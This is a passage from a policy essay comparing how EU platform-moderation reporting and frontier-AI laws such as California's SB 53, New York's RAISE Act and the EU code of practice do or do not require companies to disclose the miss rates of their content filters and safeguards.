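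The timing suggests that the EU's reporting template very likely led Meta to disclose more. Meta's previous EU report gave only reversals. Six months later, the template required recall, and Meta disclosed that Facebook's filters missed about half of the harmful content. The company's own quarterly reports still give precision without a miss rate.

Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight platforms' reports. For example, Pinterest gave no accuracy figures by language, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave them by country instead. Platforms must also record individual moderation decisions in a public EU database, so outsiders can compare the reports with it. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database had only 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before platforms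 publish them.

Figures on appeals are easier to find but don't measure well how many harmful posts platforms miss. Over two years, platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaint systems, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). People mostly challenge decisions they think are wrong, so the 30% figure overstates the error rate for all decisions. It also leaves out harmful posts that nobody reported.

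The second round of reports on the template was due by the end of August 2026. One or two rounds are too few to show whether publishing recall leads platforms to catch more.

### Frontier AI

The newest rules cover the most capable AI models, and none of them requires a developer to publish the miss rate of a filter.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This should help readers notice a weakened promise, because they can compare the full texts instead of relying on the summaries that Zhu found incomplete.

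A change to a filter is easier to miss, because the framework may stay the same. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by 85%, SB 53 did not require it to publish the miss rate before and after. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these so narrowly that most misses would not qualify. For example, if a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions and they never use them, that does not count as an incident.

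Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and that the wording was ambiguous. There would be less to dispute if a company's framework committed it to a maximum miss rate on a named test.

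New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was later amended to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't require them to disclose error rates for their safeguards either.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, at least in what companies must tell regulators. Companies that sign it agree to assess how well their safeguards work and how easily people could get around them. They must report the results to the EU's AI Office and update the report if a change seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Removing an important filter could require an update, but a series of small threshold changes might not. The public gets at most a summary. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying EU law still applies to Meta. The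 European Commission has been able to enforce that law against model developers since August 2026.

In their own frameworks, companies mostly promise adequate safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They rarely commit to an error rate, so a company can loosen a filter and still consider it adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish some error rates, as the earlier cases show, but they choose which ones.

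### Which features made a difference

Reporting rules seem to work better when they name the exact figure companies must report. Meta could satisfy a general duty to report errors with its rate of reversals, but it disclosed a miss rate when a template included a row for recall. The rules must also define recall exactly, or companies can report the share of known harm that they caught automatically instead. Regulators could fix this by requiring every platform to calculate recall from a random sample of what users post or see.

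It also helps when someone independent controls the test. TREC's coordinators kept some of their test email private, and the antivirus laboratories compared the software they had received with what the public could download. Platforms and AI developers mostly test their own systems. Reporting rules also need someone to reject incomplete reports. Few journals did this for STARD, and nobody seems to have done it for the first EU templates.

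There is least evidence on whether any of these rules reduced misses, which is the most important question. STARD's researchers counted checklist items, and Trujillo and colleagues examined the quality of reports. Lu's nursing-home study suggests that publishing some aspects of quality can draw effort away from the others, but it didn't test whether publishing the rest would bring that effort back. The EU reports could eventually provide such a test if platforms keep their definitions the same between rounds and someone independently measures a sample of posts.
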